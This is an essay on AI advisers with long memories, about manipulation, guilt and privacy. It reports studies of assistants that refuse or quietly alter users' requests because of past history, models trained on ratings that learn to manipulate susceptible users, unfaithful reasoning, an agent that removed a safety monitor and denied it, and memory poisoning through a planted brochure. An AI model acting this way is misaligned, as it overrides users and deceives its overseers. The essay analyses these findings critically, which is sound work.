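Maya tends to feel too guilty, which is the opposite of the problem the people in the forum have. Suppose her mother released her from the promise, but Maya still believes she is betraying her mother. An assistant that aimed only to spare her blame would happen to give the right answer, while one that mirrored her view would confirm guilt that doesn't fit.

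Jain and colleagues tested mirroring on political topics by having students rate, on a four-point scale, how closely a model's explanations matched their own views. Reading a student's conversations increased the match only when the model could infer the student's views. Explanations from a model that inferred those views very accurately scored about a quarter to half a point higher than explanations from a model that could not infer them. If the same is true of moral views, which the researchers did not test, an assistant that more accurately inferred how Maya sees her promise would be more likely to repeat her mistake to her as advice.

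### Profiles that outlast the guilt

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied assistants that give too much weight to what a user said earlier, unlike sycophantic assistants, which give too much weight to what the user thinks now. Yang calls it "relational schema lock-in" when an assistant lets its accumulated understanding of a user override the user's current instruction without permission.

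In the first of three studies, Yang collected 118 public reports from users of AI systems. One person asked an assistant for one more image prompt and said it would be the last attempt. The assistant listed the earlier "final" attempts, called the request procrastination and refused. Another assistant brought up a user's remark about poor sleep when it refused an unrelated technical request. Yang selected these reports, so they show that users encounter such behavior but not how often.

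The second study tested six models. Each model discussed a decision over ten rounds with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee. The executive then changed course, for instance by asking for an email offering the employee the job back. Five of the models also received such requests with no earlier conversation, and they complied all 130 times. After the conversations, the results varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 wrote the document in all 45 trials, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 4 and usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider.

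The six models delivered 197 documents, 71 of which contained changes that the executive had not requested. DeepSeek V4-Pro altered 29 of its 44, nearly always by adding an apology, self-blame or other conciliatory language. An assistant that did this when writing to Maya's relatives about the care home could apologize on her behalf for a wrong she hadn't done.

In the third study, 360 people imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a startup. Each worked with an assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, on a letter recommending the company to other investors. When circumstances changed, they told the assistant to write a letter cancelling their own investment. In the group whose assistant obeyed, 88.3% sent the letter. In another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 75% sent it, including 11 people who said afterwards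 that they wanted to cancel. On average, this group did not think the assistant had questioned their decision any more than the first group did.

The same experiment compared two ways for the assistant to question the cancellation. In one group, it repeated the participant's own strongest reason for investing. In the other, it mentioned nothing specific from the earlier conversation. The cancellation letter went out in 46.8% of cases in the first group and 55.0% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so repeating people's own words had no clear extra effect. But each group had only about 60 people, and a reason for backing an imaginary startup is a poor stand-in for something as personal as a promise to one's mother.

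Yang's second and third studies covered only what happened within a single conversation or session. Yang thinks the results may extend to memory that lasts between conversations, but did not test this.

If they do extend, Maya could have trouble leaving her guilt behind. Suppose her father now needs two people to lift him, so guilt about breaking the promise would no longer fit. She asks the assistant to accept a place for him at the care home. But she has told it for years that she would never send him away, and her profile describes her as determined to keep him at home. The assistant might ask whether she is just exhausted again. Or it might write an email asking the home to hold the place for a month instead of accepting it, and Maya might send the email without noticing the change.

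Maya could have asked the assistant in advance to remind her of her promise if she ever wavered. In one of the reports Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn made a similar request, telling an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for some, the assistant refused, and the programmer was delighted. Maya's request would give the assistant permission to bring up the promise, but it wouldn't make guilt fitting once she could no longer care for her father alone.

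Better updating would help with some outdated facts more than others. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT uses the date to change a note that someone is going to Singapore in July to say that the person went. It couldn't use a date to work out when Maya has repaid what she owed her mother, or when her father's illness has made the promise impossible to keep. According to Windows Report, OpenAI's score for long-term accuracy rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026, a large improvement, but many notes could still be outdated.

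An assistant with a long memory can therefore have both of the problems the dilemma describes. It may know enough about Maya to exploit her, yet misjudge her guilt because its picture of her is old or flattering. The argument's conclusion allows for this, because a persuader who cannot judge fit may still be able to exploit her.

### New purposes, new owners and tampering

A cousin who knows Maya well can't pass on all of that knowledge, but a company can copy a user profile in seconds. Unlike Aristotle's doctor, a profile has no desires, so its effect on Maya depends on who is using it at the time, which can change even if its contents stay the same.

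The same company could find a new use for it. Dash and colleagues contrast ChatGPT's memory with the data that Google, Instagram and TikTok collect to sort people into groups for advertisers. That kind of advertising needs only broad interests, whereas ChatGPT's entries record individual goals and intentions. Suppose the company behind Maya's assistant began charging care homes to recommend their rooms. The homes would not need to see her profile. The assistant could use the promise to decide how to present the most expensive room, although Maya had mentioned the promise only to get help with a speech.

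Nobody would need to plan this in detail. If the company rewarded the assistant for bookings, the assistant might start mentioning the promise because bookings tended to follow. Li and colleagues argue that the company should disclose any hidden incentive behind the advice or change the assistant's objective.

Another company could also acquire the profile by buying the first company or its records. Maya may have had good reasons to trust the original company, such as its privacy promises or its lack of advertising. The new owner would get what she disclosed because of that trust, but might not share the original company's aims. Dorri and Zwick are especially concerned about companies reusing memories in other areas, such as insurance, credit and employment. An insurer, for example, might be interested in how often Maya's father falls. Keeping the profile only on Maya's own device would prevent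 some of these transfers.

A thief could steal the profile from the company. Dorri and Zwick list data breaches among the ways accumulated memories can harm people. Someone who stole Maya's profile could write to her posing as her father's hospital, mention his allergy, and demand an urgent payment. Her fear would not fit, because the emergency would be invented, but the true details would make the message hard to doubt.

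An outsider might also change what the assistant remembers without reading the profile. An assistant that draws on Maya's email takes in text that other people wrote. A dishonest care home could send her a brochure and write in it, for the software to read, that Maya had promised her mother to pay for the best room available. Whether this worked would depend on how well the software distinguished what Maya says from what others send her. If it saved the claim as a fact about her, the false promise might influence a conversation weeks later, when neither Maya nor the company had any reason to think of the brochure. Even an assistant trying to judge fit honestly could then conclude that she ought to feel guilty about choosing a cheaper room.

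## Whether good aims and binding duties make the knowledge safe

Maya could let her adviser know everything about her and rely on the adviser's good character, or on a law, to prevent misuse. This doesn't refute the dilemma, but people accept the same risk when they confide in a doctor, and Maya might not worry much if her adviser could exploit her but almost never did.

### Aristotle's defense of rhetoric

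Aristotle addresses a similar worry about teaching persuasion. In the *Rhetoric*, he grants that someone who uses the power of speech unjustly can do great harm, but replies that this is true of every good thing except virtue, and especially of the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and military command. He also thinks a speaker should be able to argue either side of a case, in order to see the facts clearly and answer opponents who argue unfairly. He adds that speakers should not persuade people to do wrong. Similarly, an adviser who understands how a care-home manager could use Maya's promise can warn her about it.

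Aristotle thinks that one rational skill can produce opposite results, and that moral purpose rather than ability makes someone a sophist. He adds that people who argue to deceive are called "sophists" and people who argue for the sake of arguing well are called "dialecticians", but that honest and dishonest public speakers are both called "rhetoricians". Maya has the same problem with the word "adviser", which covers both honest and dishonest advisers.

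Garver (1993), in *Deception in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, argues that "art and virtue are distinct masters", so mastering rhetoric doesn't make a speaker more moral. Aristotle wants speakers to rely on argument, but this limits their methods, not their aims, since a skilled speaker can argue for either side. An adviser could therefore give Maya only good grounds for her fear, as Dow's standard requires, and still argue for whichever care home paid the highest commission.

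Garver also takes seriously the possibility that the sophist will win. Aristotle says in his *Ethics* that courageous men don't make the best soldiers, because men with nothing to lose but their lives face danger more readily. Garver would rather be an honest speaker, but might hire a sophist as a lawyer. A care home choosing an AI system to answer inquiries might likewise prefer a less honest one, so an honest developer could lose business because of its good aims. According to Garver, Aristotle leaves it to legislators to deal with the harm that bad rhetoric does, as they would with any other harm to the city.

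### Friends, therapists and doctors

No law stops Maya's cousin from using the promise against her. Noggle thinks friends and relatives have implicitly agreed not to manipulate each other, and that genuine friendship would be impossible otherwise. He doubts people have such an agreement with strangers, because an agreement has to be enforceable and people can seldom be sure that a stranger manipulated them. Friends know each other well enough to tell, but Noggle points out that blame and punishment are often the wrong way to deal with a friend.

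The cousin also has reasons not to manipulate Maya that a chatbot lacks. She would lose Maya's affection if Maya found out, and Maya knows the cousin's weak points too.

Therapists have no such friendship to protect, and they must learn where their patients are weak. In one of Noggle's examples, a psychologist uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs about what she has reason to do. Noggle counts this as therapy, although the same technique could be used for brainwashing. Because helpful and harmful treatment can look alike, the professions have rules about how members may use their influence.

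The American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids psychologists to exploit their clients. Under the American Medical Association's *Code of Medical Ethics*, a doctor who starts a romance with a former patient acts unethically if the doctor exploits trust, knowledge, emotions or influence gained during treatment. Neither code limits what doctors and therapists learn in order to make the knowledge itself safe.

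The psychologists' code also forbids sex with a current client and requires psychologists to wait at least two years after therapy ends before considering it. A licensing board can enforce this rule without judging anyone's motives because the act is easy to define, whereas nobody could list in advance everything a therapist must not say about a promise.

Results don't help much in judging an adviser either. Garver notes that Aristotle groups medicine with prophecy and philosophy as fields where people can fake skill without getting caught. On Garver's reading, the more a practice has internal standards, the less outsiders can judge it by its success. An honest adviser might leave Maya sadder about a hard choice than a manipulative one would.

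### Companies with a doctor's duties

The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed giving technology companies fiduciary duties like those of doctors. In law, a fiduciary must act in another person's interest because that person has to trust them. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Balkin argues that people depend on some online companies much as they depend on their doctors and lawyers. They reveal a great deal to these companies but can't see what the companies do with the information. In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), he describes duties of confidentiality, care and loyalty, and argues that they should also bind any other company that receives the data.

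These duties would be lighter than a doctor's. A company could still make money from personal data, but not by inviting people's trust and then using what they disclosed against them. The company behind Maya's assistant could charge her a subscription, but it couldn't sell her a more expensive room by using her promise.

Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to the corporation and its stockholders. If a company makes money by holding people's attention and selling it to advertisers, what is good for users will often be bad for stockholders. Medicine does not depend on putting money before patients, though a doctor may be tempted to do so. Khan and Pozen feared that the proposal would make such companies look more trustworthy without changing their business model.

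Balkin replied in 2020 that directors' duties to stockholders don't permit them to break the law, so if a statute required loyalty to users, directors would have to pursue profit within that law. This answers the legal objection but not the commercial one, because a company that couldn't openly profit from Maya's guilt would still have a reason to look for ways to do so that are hard to prove in court.

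Some AI companies have a legal form that weakens stockholders' claims. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company launched the roadshow for its proposed initial public offering on November 10, 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation incorporated in Delaware, where the directors of such a company must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company materially affects. But only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty. Maya could not sue as a user, so the duty gives her much less than Balkin's proposal would.

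### The rules developers write for their models

AI developers have also published rules for how their models should treat users. Anthropic relies more on good aims and OpenAI more on duties. Anthropic wants Claude to be a "genuinely good, wise, and virtuous agent". OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It wants them to follow a chain of command made up of its public rulebook, the Model Spec, and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character. The difference is one of degree, since Anthropic's constitution includes some absolute rules.

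The January 2026 text of the constitution requires Claude's appeals to emotion to be "accurate and relevant" and forbids "persuasion techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". It also forbids creating false impressions through selective emphasis, which would rule out reminding Maya that she once called her promise sacred while leaving out her remark that her mother would have hated to see her so exhausted. These rules cover only Claude's own assertions. If a care-home manager asked Claude to write Maya a manipulative letter, Anthropic's separate principles about avoiding harm would apply.

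One of Anthropic's examples is close to Maya's situation. A person whose pet has died of a preventable illness asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to claim that nothing could have been done. Claude could instead point out that things are clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, and that the owner's grief reflects how much they cared. It may choose what to emphasize as long as it doesn't deceive. The example shows how a good aim can guide the use of painful knowledge, because a cruel adviser could use the same fact about the illness to make the owner feel much worse.

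In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI commits not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation or to undermine human autonomy. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines did not change.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as rules built around underlying values. One of these is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user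 has already made.

Under that rule, an assistant that expected Maya to regret choosing the care home could tell her so, but it couldn't steer her away from the home as if she had already changed her mind. The passage protects her right to decide, but unlike Anthropic's "accurate and relevant", it provides no test of whether an appeal to her guilt is fair.

The revised Spec also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories. As Mowshowitz summarizes it, the model should adapt to what it knows about a user without overgeneralizing, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information, and should use that knowledge silently or naturally where possible. Maya then wouldn't have to read a list of her troubles every time she asked a question, but she could also find it harder to notice which of them had shaped the answer.

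OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also admits that its models don't always behave as its constitution describes, and that some specialized models don't fully fit it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models on how well they followed their own developers' rules. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 79%. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, but a model with a high average can still be weak on the rule that matters most to someone like Maya.

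### The European ban on harmful manipulation

A developer can't rewrite a law the way it can rewrite its own rules. Article 5(1) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits certain manipulative uses of AI. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Point (a) covers AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. It applies only if several further conditions hold:

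- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behavior, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It causes someone to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The result causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Point (b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The system must again have the objective or effect of materially distorting behavior, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. But point (b) doesn't require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. According to the preamble to the Act, harm can build up over time, and a company can break these rules without intending harm.

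Suppose an assistant used Maya's guilt to sell her a room with a better view. A court would probably not find significant harm if the room cost an extra €20 a week, but it might if she lost her house paying for it. Point (b) does not cover her habit of blaming herself. It might cover her lack of money, if that was serious enough, and it would cover her father's age if the assistant exploited that instead.

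Article 5 regulates what people do with AI systems, not what information the systems hold. A company could store everything Maya has told it without breaching either point, although the EU's data protection law separately limits how companies collect and reuse personal data. Article 5 also has no test for whether an emotion fits. An assistant could make Maya feel guilty about a promise her mother had released her from, and the article would not forbid it unless serious harm was likely.

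Noggle suggested in 1996 that one reason the law punishes no manipulation other than fraud and perjury is that manipulative intentions are hard to prove. Article 5 reduces this difficulty by counting effects as well as objectives. But under point (a), a regulator would have to show that Maya would otherwise have chosen differently, which is nearly impossible to prove about one person. The regulator could more easily show a pattern across thousands of users, by comparing those whose assistants could draw on a profile with those whose assistants could not.

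### Aims that go wrong in training

Aristotle's sophist has chosen a bad purpose, but an AI system can learn to manipulate people without anyone wanting it to. Developers train models partly by rewarding replies that people like. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what might happen if the reward came from users' own ratings, by training small language models on feedback from simulated users in settings such as a therapy chat and a booking service. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users who gave high ratings for it. One model encouraged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through his week.

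The models learned to identify and manipulate susceptible users even when only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, while behaving properly with the rest. This makes the problem easy to miss. Even if a model manipulated every susceptible user, someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would find only two bad ones on average, and would have a 13% chance (0.98^100) of finding none.

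Williams and colleagues tried adding ordinary safety training and using another AI model to filter out problematic replies during training. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, and the models sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation.

This experiment used simulated users, but a similar problem soon affected a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had limited flattery. *SpecEval* notes that the incident led OpenAI to reveal more about how it tests its models.

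The update shows that a developer can spoil a model's behavior by accident and fail to notice before release. It isn't evidence that a commercial model has singled out susceptible users, because it flattered people in general. But an assistant with persistent memory would have more information for telling users apart than the models in the experiment did. If Maya usually rated replies highly when they confirmed her guilt, training on her ratings could teach the assistant to confirm it, even though its developer had sincerely written a rule against exploiting weaknesses.

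### Checking aims from the outside

Noggle's definition of manipulation depends on what the persuader believes is right for the target, so an investigator would have to find out how guilty the adviser thought Maya should feel. Because such beliefs are hard to discover in other people, Noggle recommends teaching people to feel guilty about their own manipulation instead of relying on blame or punishment. Anthropic's attempt to give Claude a good character is slightly similar, but its success depends on training, which is what went wrong in the experiment by Williams and colleagues.

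An investigator can learn some things about an AI system that nobody could learn about a cousin. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a company can keep a log of it. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behavior. If it did, an investigator might find in a log that an assistant had mentioned the promise because Maya agrees to more when she feels guilty.

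However, models can leave out what influenced them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to choose its answer, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models might do better or worse, but their own accounts can still be false. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

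Someone reading a log can also wrongly conclude that a model manipulated a person. Anthropic treats Claude's reasoning as a scratchpad in which it can explore ideas, so a line there about using Maya's guilt would not prove that Claude went on to use it.

Investigators can also look inside the model. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal of getting high scores from the systems that graded its answers, even where the scoring was mistaken. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three that could examine the model's inner workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. Maya can only exchange messages with hers, so she would depend on an auditor with better access.

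Another method is to run the same conversation many times and change one fact. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 copies of Maya's conversation in which the company earns nothing from her choice, and the assistant mentions the promise in 120 of them. In another 1,000 copies, the assistant is told that the company will earn a commission if Maya books the expensive room, and it mentions the promise in 310. The commission is evidently affecting what it tells her. The auditor could then add that Maya's mother released her from the promise. If the assistant still brought up the promise about as often to make her feel guilty, it would be ignoring a fact that determines whether her guilt fits.

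This method suits Klenk's account of manipulation, as indifference to a person's reasons, better than it suits Noggle's, because Klenk's doesn't require the auditor to discover what the assistant believed. The method can still fail if the assistant recognizes the test and behaves better than usual, or if the auditor doesn't think to vary the fact that matters.

Someone who would let the assistant keep its knowledge can argue that AI advisers might one day be easier to check than human ones. Without that knowledge, the assistant could no longer show Maya the evidence of her six years of care. The law could also forbid some outward acts instead of bad aims, as the psychologists' code does. For example, it could forbid companies that store people's private conversations from taking commissions on the choices they advise those people about.

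An opponent can answer that the comparison with doctors makes AI systems look safer than they are. If one doctor starts exploiting patients, other doctors don't automatically do the same, but a fault in a model's training affects every copy of the model, and millions of people might encounter it on the same day. Aristotle's defense, that virtue is the only good thing nobody can misuse, is also of limited use, because nobody can yet confirm that a model has good aims, although auditors can sometimes detect a bad one.

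The opponent's point about training is harder to answer. A ban on commissions would make it less profitable to exploit Maya deliberately, and a regulator could enforce the ban by reading contracts and accounts. But a model trained on users' ratings could learn to exploit her guilt without anyone paying for it, and the regulator would find nothing wrong in the contracts and accounts.

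## Whether fit can be judged without giving the persuader the knowledge

An adviser that never learns about the promise can't misuse it, however it was trained. So Maya might be safer withholding that knowledge than relying on the adviser's aims or on a regulator. But someone still has to judge whether her guilt fits. Maya could judge it herself, tell the adviser only the few facts it needs, or let separate software judge and pass on only the answer.

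### Leaving the judgment to Maya

An adviser makes a conditional appeal when it states the conditions under which guilt would fit and lets the person decide whether they are met. It might tell Maya that moving her father would be a reason for some guilt if she had promised to keep him at home whatever happened and could still do so safely. Guilt would not fit if her mother had released her from the promise, or if the care had become too much for one person. The adviser only needs to know that Maya is choosing a care home for a parent. She can apply the conditions without replying, using facts that perhaps nobody else has, such as the exact words of the promise.

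However, a conditional appeal can arouse guilt even when its conditions don't hold. Talk of promises to the dying will remind Maya of hers, and because she blames herself easily, she may feel accused before she hears about the exceptions. Premise 1 concerns the emotion an appeal arouses, so an adviser could violate it without saying anything false. A dishonest seller could do this on purpose by telling every customer, "If you ever let your mother down, this is your chance to make it up to her." Most people can think of something, and the seller doesn't need to know what it is. If anyone complains, he can say that he accused nobody.

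An honest adviser could mention the exceptions first. It has to start somewhere, but that doesn't excuse any order it chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar argument about doctors, who must describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, or at least put one of them first. Some people conclude that a doctor who deliberately picks the more persuasive one isn't manipulating anybody. The reply is that a passenger on a crowded subway can't help bumping into people, but still may not deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. Likewise, having to open with something would not excuse an adviser that opened with the promise because it would upset Maya most.

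Conditional appeals also leave the judgment to someone who may be bad at making it. Maya has the best information about her promise, but she may decide every condition against herself, for example by insisting that she could manage another year. Someone who seldom feels guilty would make the opposite mistake. The method works best for people whose sense of guilt is already about right, who need the least help. Maya could ask her cousin to apply the conditions more fairly, but then the cousin would have to learn the facts.

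The adviser may learn them too. If Maya answers, "She never released me," she has told the adviser what it was careful not to ask. A printed leaflet could make the same conditional appeal without this risk, though it couldn't detect that she was upset and stop.

### Telling the adviser as little as possible

Maya could instead give the adviser only the facts that this appeal requires, and the software would delete them after the conversation.

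The theory of contextual integrity offers a rule for deciding which facts to share. Helen Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, argues that gathering and sharing information should suit the context and follow its norms of distribution. On this view, privacy depends on where information goes, so the same fact can be appropriate to share in one setting but not in another. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate to share details of one's physical condition but not one's salary. Norms can also require disclosure. Nissenbaum (2007) points to the rules of confidentiality in law and medicine as established examples.

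Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, set out what one has to look at to judge a flow of information:

- who sends it, who receives it and whom it is about
- the activity in which it takes place
- the kind of information
- the terms, such as an understanding that the receiver will not pass it on

Maya tells her adviser about the promise so that she can think through her decision, on the understanding that the adviser won't repeat it. Sharing the information this way is appropriate. If the adviser told the care-home manager, the same information would reach someone new and break the terms on which Maya shared it. Her overdraft is relevant when she compares fees, but the adviser doesn't need to know about it to discuss her guilt.

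Contextual integrity therefore gives Maya a reason to leave out her overdraft, and usually her insomnia. But even information that is proper to share can give the receiver the means to exploit someone. The promise clearly belongs in a conversation about guilt, and it is also what a dishonest adviser would most like to know.

Software also has trouble following the rule. For *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) invented ten people with an average of 147 facts each. They gave language models all the facts about a person and had them write messages on that person's behalf, for example to a financial adviser, who would need to know about income but not high blood pressure. The researchers counted a fact as leaked if a model ever revealed it in a message where it didn't belong. With GPT-5, 0.1% of the facts had leaked after one task and 9.6% after 40. When GPT-5 wrote each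 message five times, the share rose to 25.1%. Small risks add up quickly, so a fact with a 2% chance of slipping into any one message has a 55% chance of appearing in at least one of 40 (1 − 0.98^40).

The models tended to identify the right area of life but not the right level of detail. An assistant writing to a care home on Maya's behalf might properly mention that she has been her father's only carer, but then unnecessarily add why she feels bad about stopping. When the researchers told models to be careful about privacy, the models tended to share everything or nothing.

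Training can reduce leaks. *It Takes Two* (2026) describes a method that kept a small model's leak rate below 5%, compared with about 26% after 48 tasks on the same test without it. But *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites another benchmark, PersistBench, which tests whether models keep memories from one area of life out of answers about another. The median failure rate was 53%. Removing a fact before the model sees it is safer than asking the model to ignore it.

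Deleting the facts afterwards would prevent some of the harm that comes from memory. In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) invented 288 histories whose conversations revealed a sensitive fact only when combined. In one, details from four conversations showed that the user was repaying overdue rent at a particular neighborhood center on a particular date. A small model then did an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact, but it repeatedly stated the whole fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the memory system. The rate was 22.9% when the model could read the full history and zero when it had no history. So if Maya's assistant had forgotten each conversation, it could not have connected her insomnia, her overdraft and her promise.

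Deleting a record doesn't stop anyone from using it beforehand and, as Yang and colleagues point out, doesn't take back what someone has already learned from it. A manager who hears about the promise at two o'clock can sell Maya the expensive room by half past two. An adviser that deletes everything also loses its record of how badly Maya took the last reminder.

### Separating the judge from the persuader

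Bagdasarian and colleagues designed AirGapAgent for assistants that deal with outsiders, such as a restaurant taking a booking. A dishonest outsider can invent circumstances that seem to justify sharing more private data. In a test, one such message reduced the share of private data that an assistant running on Google's Gemini Ultra protected from 94% to 45%.

AirGapAgent divides the assistant in two. One model reads the user's request and the whole profile, but nothing from the outsider, and picks out the facts the task requires. A second model talks to the outsider and has only those facts. An outsider can still fool the second model, but it can't reveal the rest of the profile because it never received it. The design protected 97% of private data against the same attack. If the outsider has a good reason to want more, the assistant has to ask the user.

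Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, argue that sharing each fact whole or not at all is too crude. Their system also makes facts vaguer, so that a home address becomes "departing from the Paris area" and a list of medicines becomes a food allergy. They tested it with GPT-5 assistants arranging travel. Attackers obtained the private data they wanted in 67.3% of attempts against an adapted version of AirGapAgent, and in 5.5% against the new system. For facts that were both private and useful for the task, as Maya's promise is, the figures were 76.2% and 23.8%.

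The same system also filters an outsider's messages by converting them into fixed fields, such as price and room type, and discarding everything else, so flattery and false urgency never reach the assistant. If a care home's sales agent wrote to Maya's assistant, the assistant would receive the monthly fee without any remark about what her mother would have wanted. However, the filter would also remove an emotional appeal that fitted. A former resident's account of being left on the floor all night might arrive as a low inspection grade. The expensive room would still get through because it is a genuine offer with an accurate price. Most of the manipulation that got past the filter in the tests was of this kind, with outsiders proposing genuine products beyond what the user had asked for.

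None of these systems judges emotions, but an adviser could use a similar division. Suppose a component on Maya's side, the keeper, holds her profile. The adviser asks whether guilt about moving her father would fit, and the keeper answers "a little" without giving its reasons. The adviser can now infer that a mild appeal to guilt could meet premise 1, but it gets no information about the promise, the mother or the six years of care. The keeper has the personal knowledge that premise 2 requires. Premise 3 then fails if the verdict on fit alone is not enough to exploit her.

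The adviser's ignorance weakens its appeal. It can tell Maya that a little guilt would be fitting, but it can't say why, and on Dow's account the grounds for an emotion make an appeal to it legitimate. Maya may already know the grounds. If she doesn't, the keeper could show them to her without showing the adviser.

The division has to be between two separate models, because a single model that held Maya's profile could reveal information about her even if it were instructed to keep the profile private. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found that models' ordinary replies contained traces of information they were keeping private, even though the models refused to reveal it when asked.

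### Keeping the profile on Maya's own device

The keeper could run on Maya's phone. According to *Forget to Improve* (2026), Apple, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Alibaba all now ship language models that run on phones. A company that bought the adviser's business would then not acquire her profile, and a thief who broke into the adviser's servers would not find it. She might also find the profile easier to correct. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) warns that people may struggle to inspect, move or correct a memory that a service controls. *MemArena* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that keep personal memory on the device, points out that uploading the memory to a more powerful model would defeat the purpose of keeping it there.

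But a model on a phone may judge fit less well. *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) describes models small enough to run locally as considerably weaker than those in the cloud, especially on multi-step tasks. Even people find it hard to decide how far six years of care have fulfilled a promise. The same paper explores a compromise in which a cloud model, without seeing the user's data, writes a program that asks the local model small, self-contained questions about the data. A small model might not be able to judge how guilty Maya should feel, but it could probably tell whether an email from her mother released her from the promise.

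Other designs send the cloud a disguised version of what the person wrote. *MemPrivacy* (2026) describes software that replaces private details with labels before the text leaves the device, and puts the details back when the answer returns. This works well for an account number but would work less well for Maya, because a label such as "promise to a dead parent" contains most of what a manipulator would want to know.

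*Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (Salemi, 2026) proposes having a cloud model draft an answer a few words at a time without seeing the person's profile, while a small model on the person's device replaces words that don't suit them. In tests of personalised answers to questions, this method scored 90.3% to 95.7% as high as a large model that could read the whole profile. It leaked only 1.5% to 3.5% more than sending the question alone. But if the answer were an emotional appeal, the small model would be using Maya's whole profile to choose words that influence her. The original argument would apply to the small model, because it would be a persuader with personal knowledge.

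### What a verdict gives away

A verdict on whether Maya's guilt fits is itself information about her. A seller who hears it learns exactly what the seller in the earlier numerical example learned, so it helps him whenever fit predicts susceptibility well enough. If the same fact makes guilt fit and makes a reminder work, he gains as much from the verdict as from the fact itself.

Suppose the care-home manager learns only that a little guilt about the move would fit. He can guess that Maya once made someone a promise. He might say that families often make promises in these situations, and watch her face. Learning this helps him less than knowing about her mother would, but it still helps him.

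A verdict that guilt would not fit is harder to exploit, but if the keeper gave only that verdict, a manager who knew the policy could take silence to mean that guilt does fit. The keeper could instead take the manager's message and deliver it to Maya only if the emotion fitted and was relevant, without telling him whether it had done so. He would then learn nothing unless Maya's behavior revealed the answer, for instance if she wrote back about her mother.

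A keeper that answers many questions gives away much more. Each yes-or-no answer at best halves the number of possible profiles, so 20 answers can distinguish 2^20 profiles, or about a million. If the keeper chooses among four strengths of guilt instead, ten answers are enough. Real questions usually reveal less. An answer that would be "yes" for nine people in ten carries less than half the information of one that divides people evenly.

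The manager could learn a great deal about Maya by changing one detail of his question at a time. He might ask whether guilt would fit if she moved her father this month, then whether it would still fit if her mother had agreed to the move. If the answer changed from yes to no, he would know that the guilt had something to do with her mother. Salemi raises the same problem about disguised profiles: a company that holds any usable version of a profile can question it without involving the person. A keeper that answers every question gives the manager much the same power.

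Vague answers can also be combined. Abdelnabi and colleagues concede that a region, a family structure and an allergy might together identify someone, even if none of them would alone.

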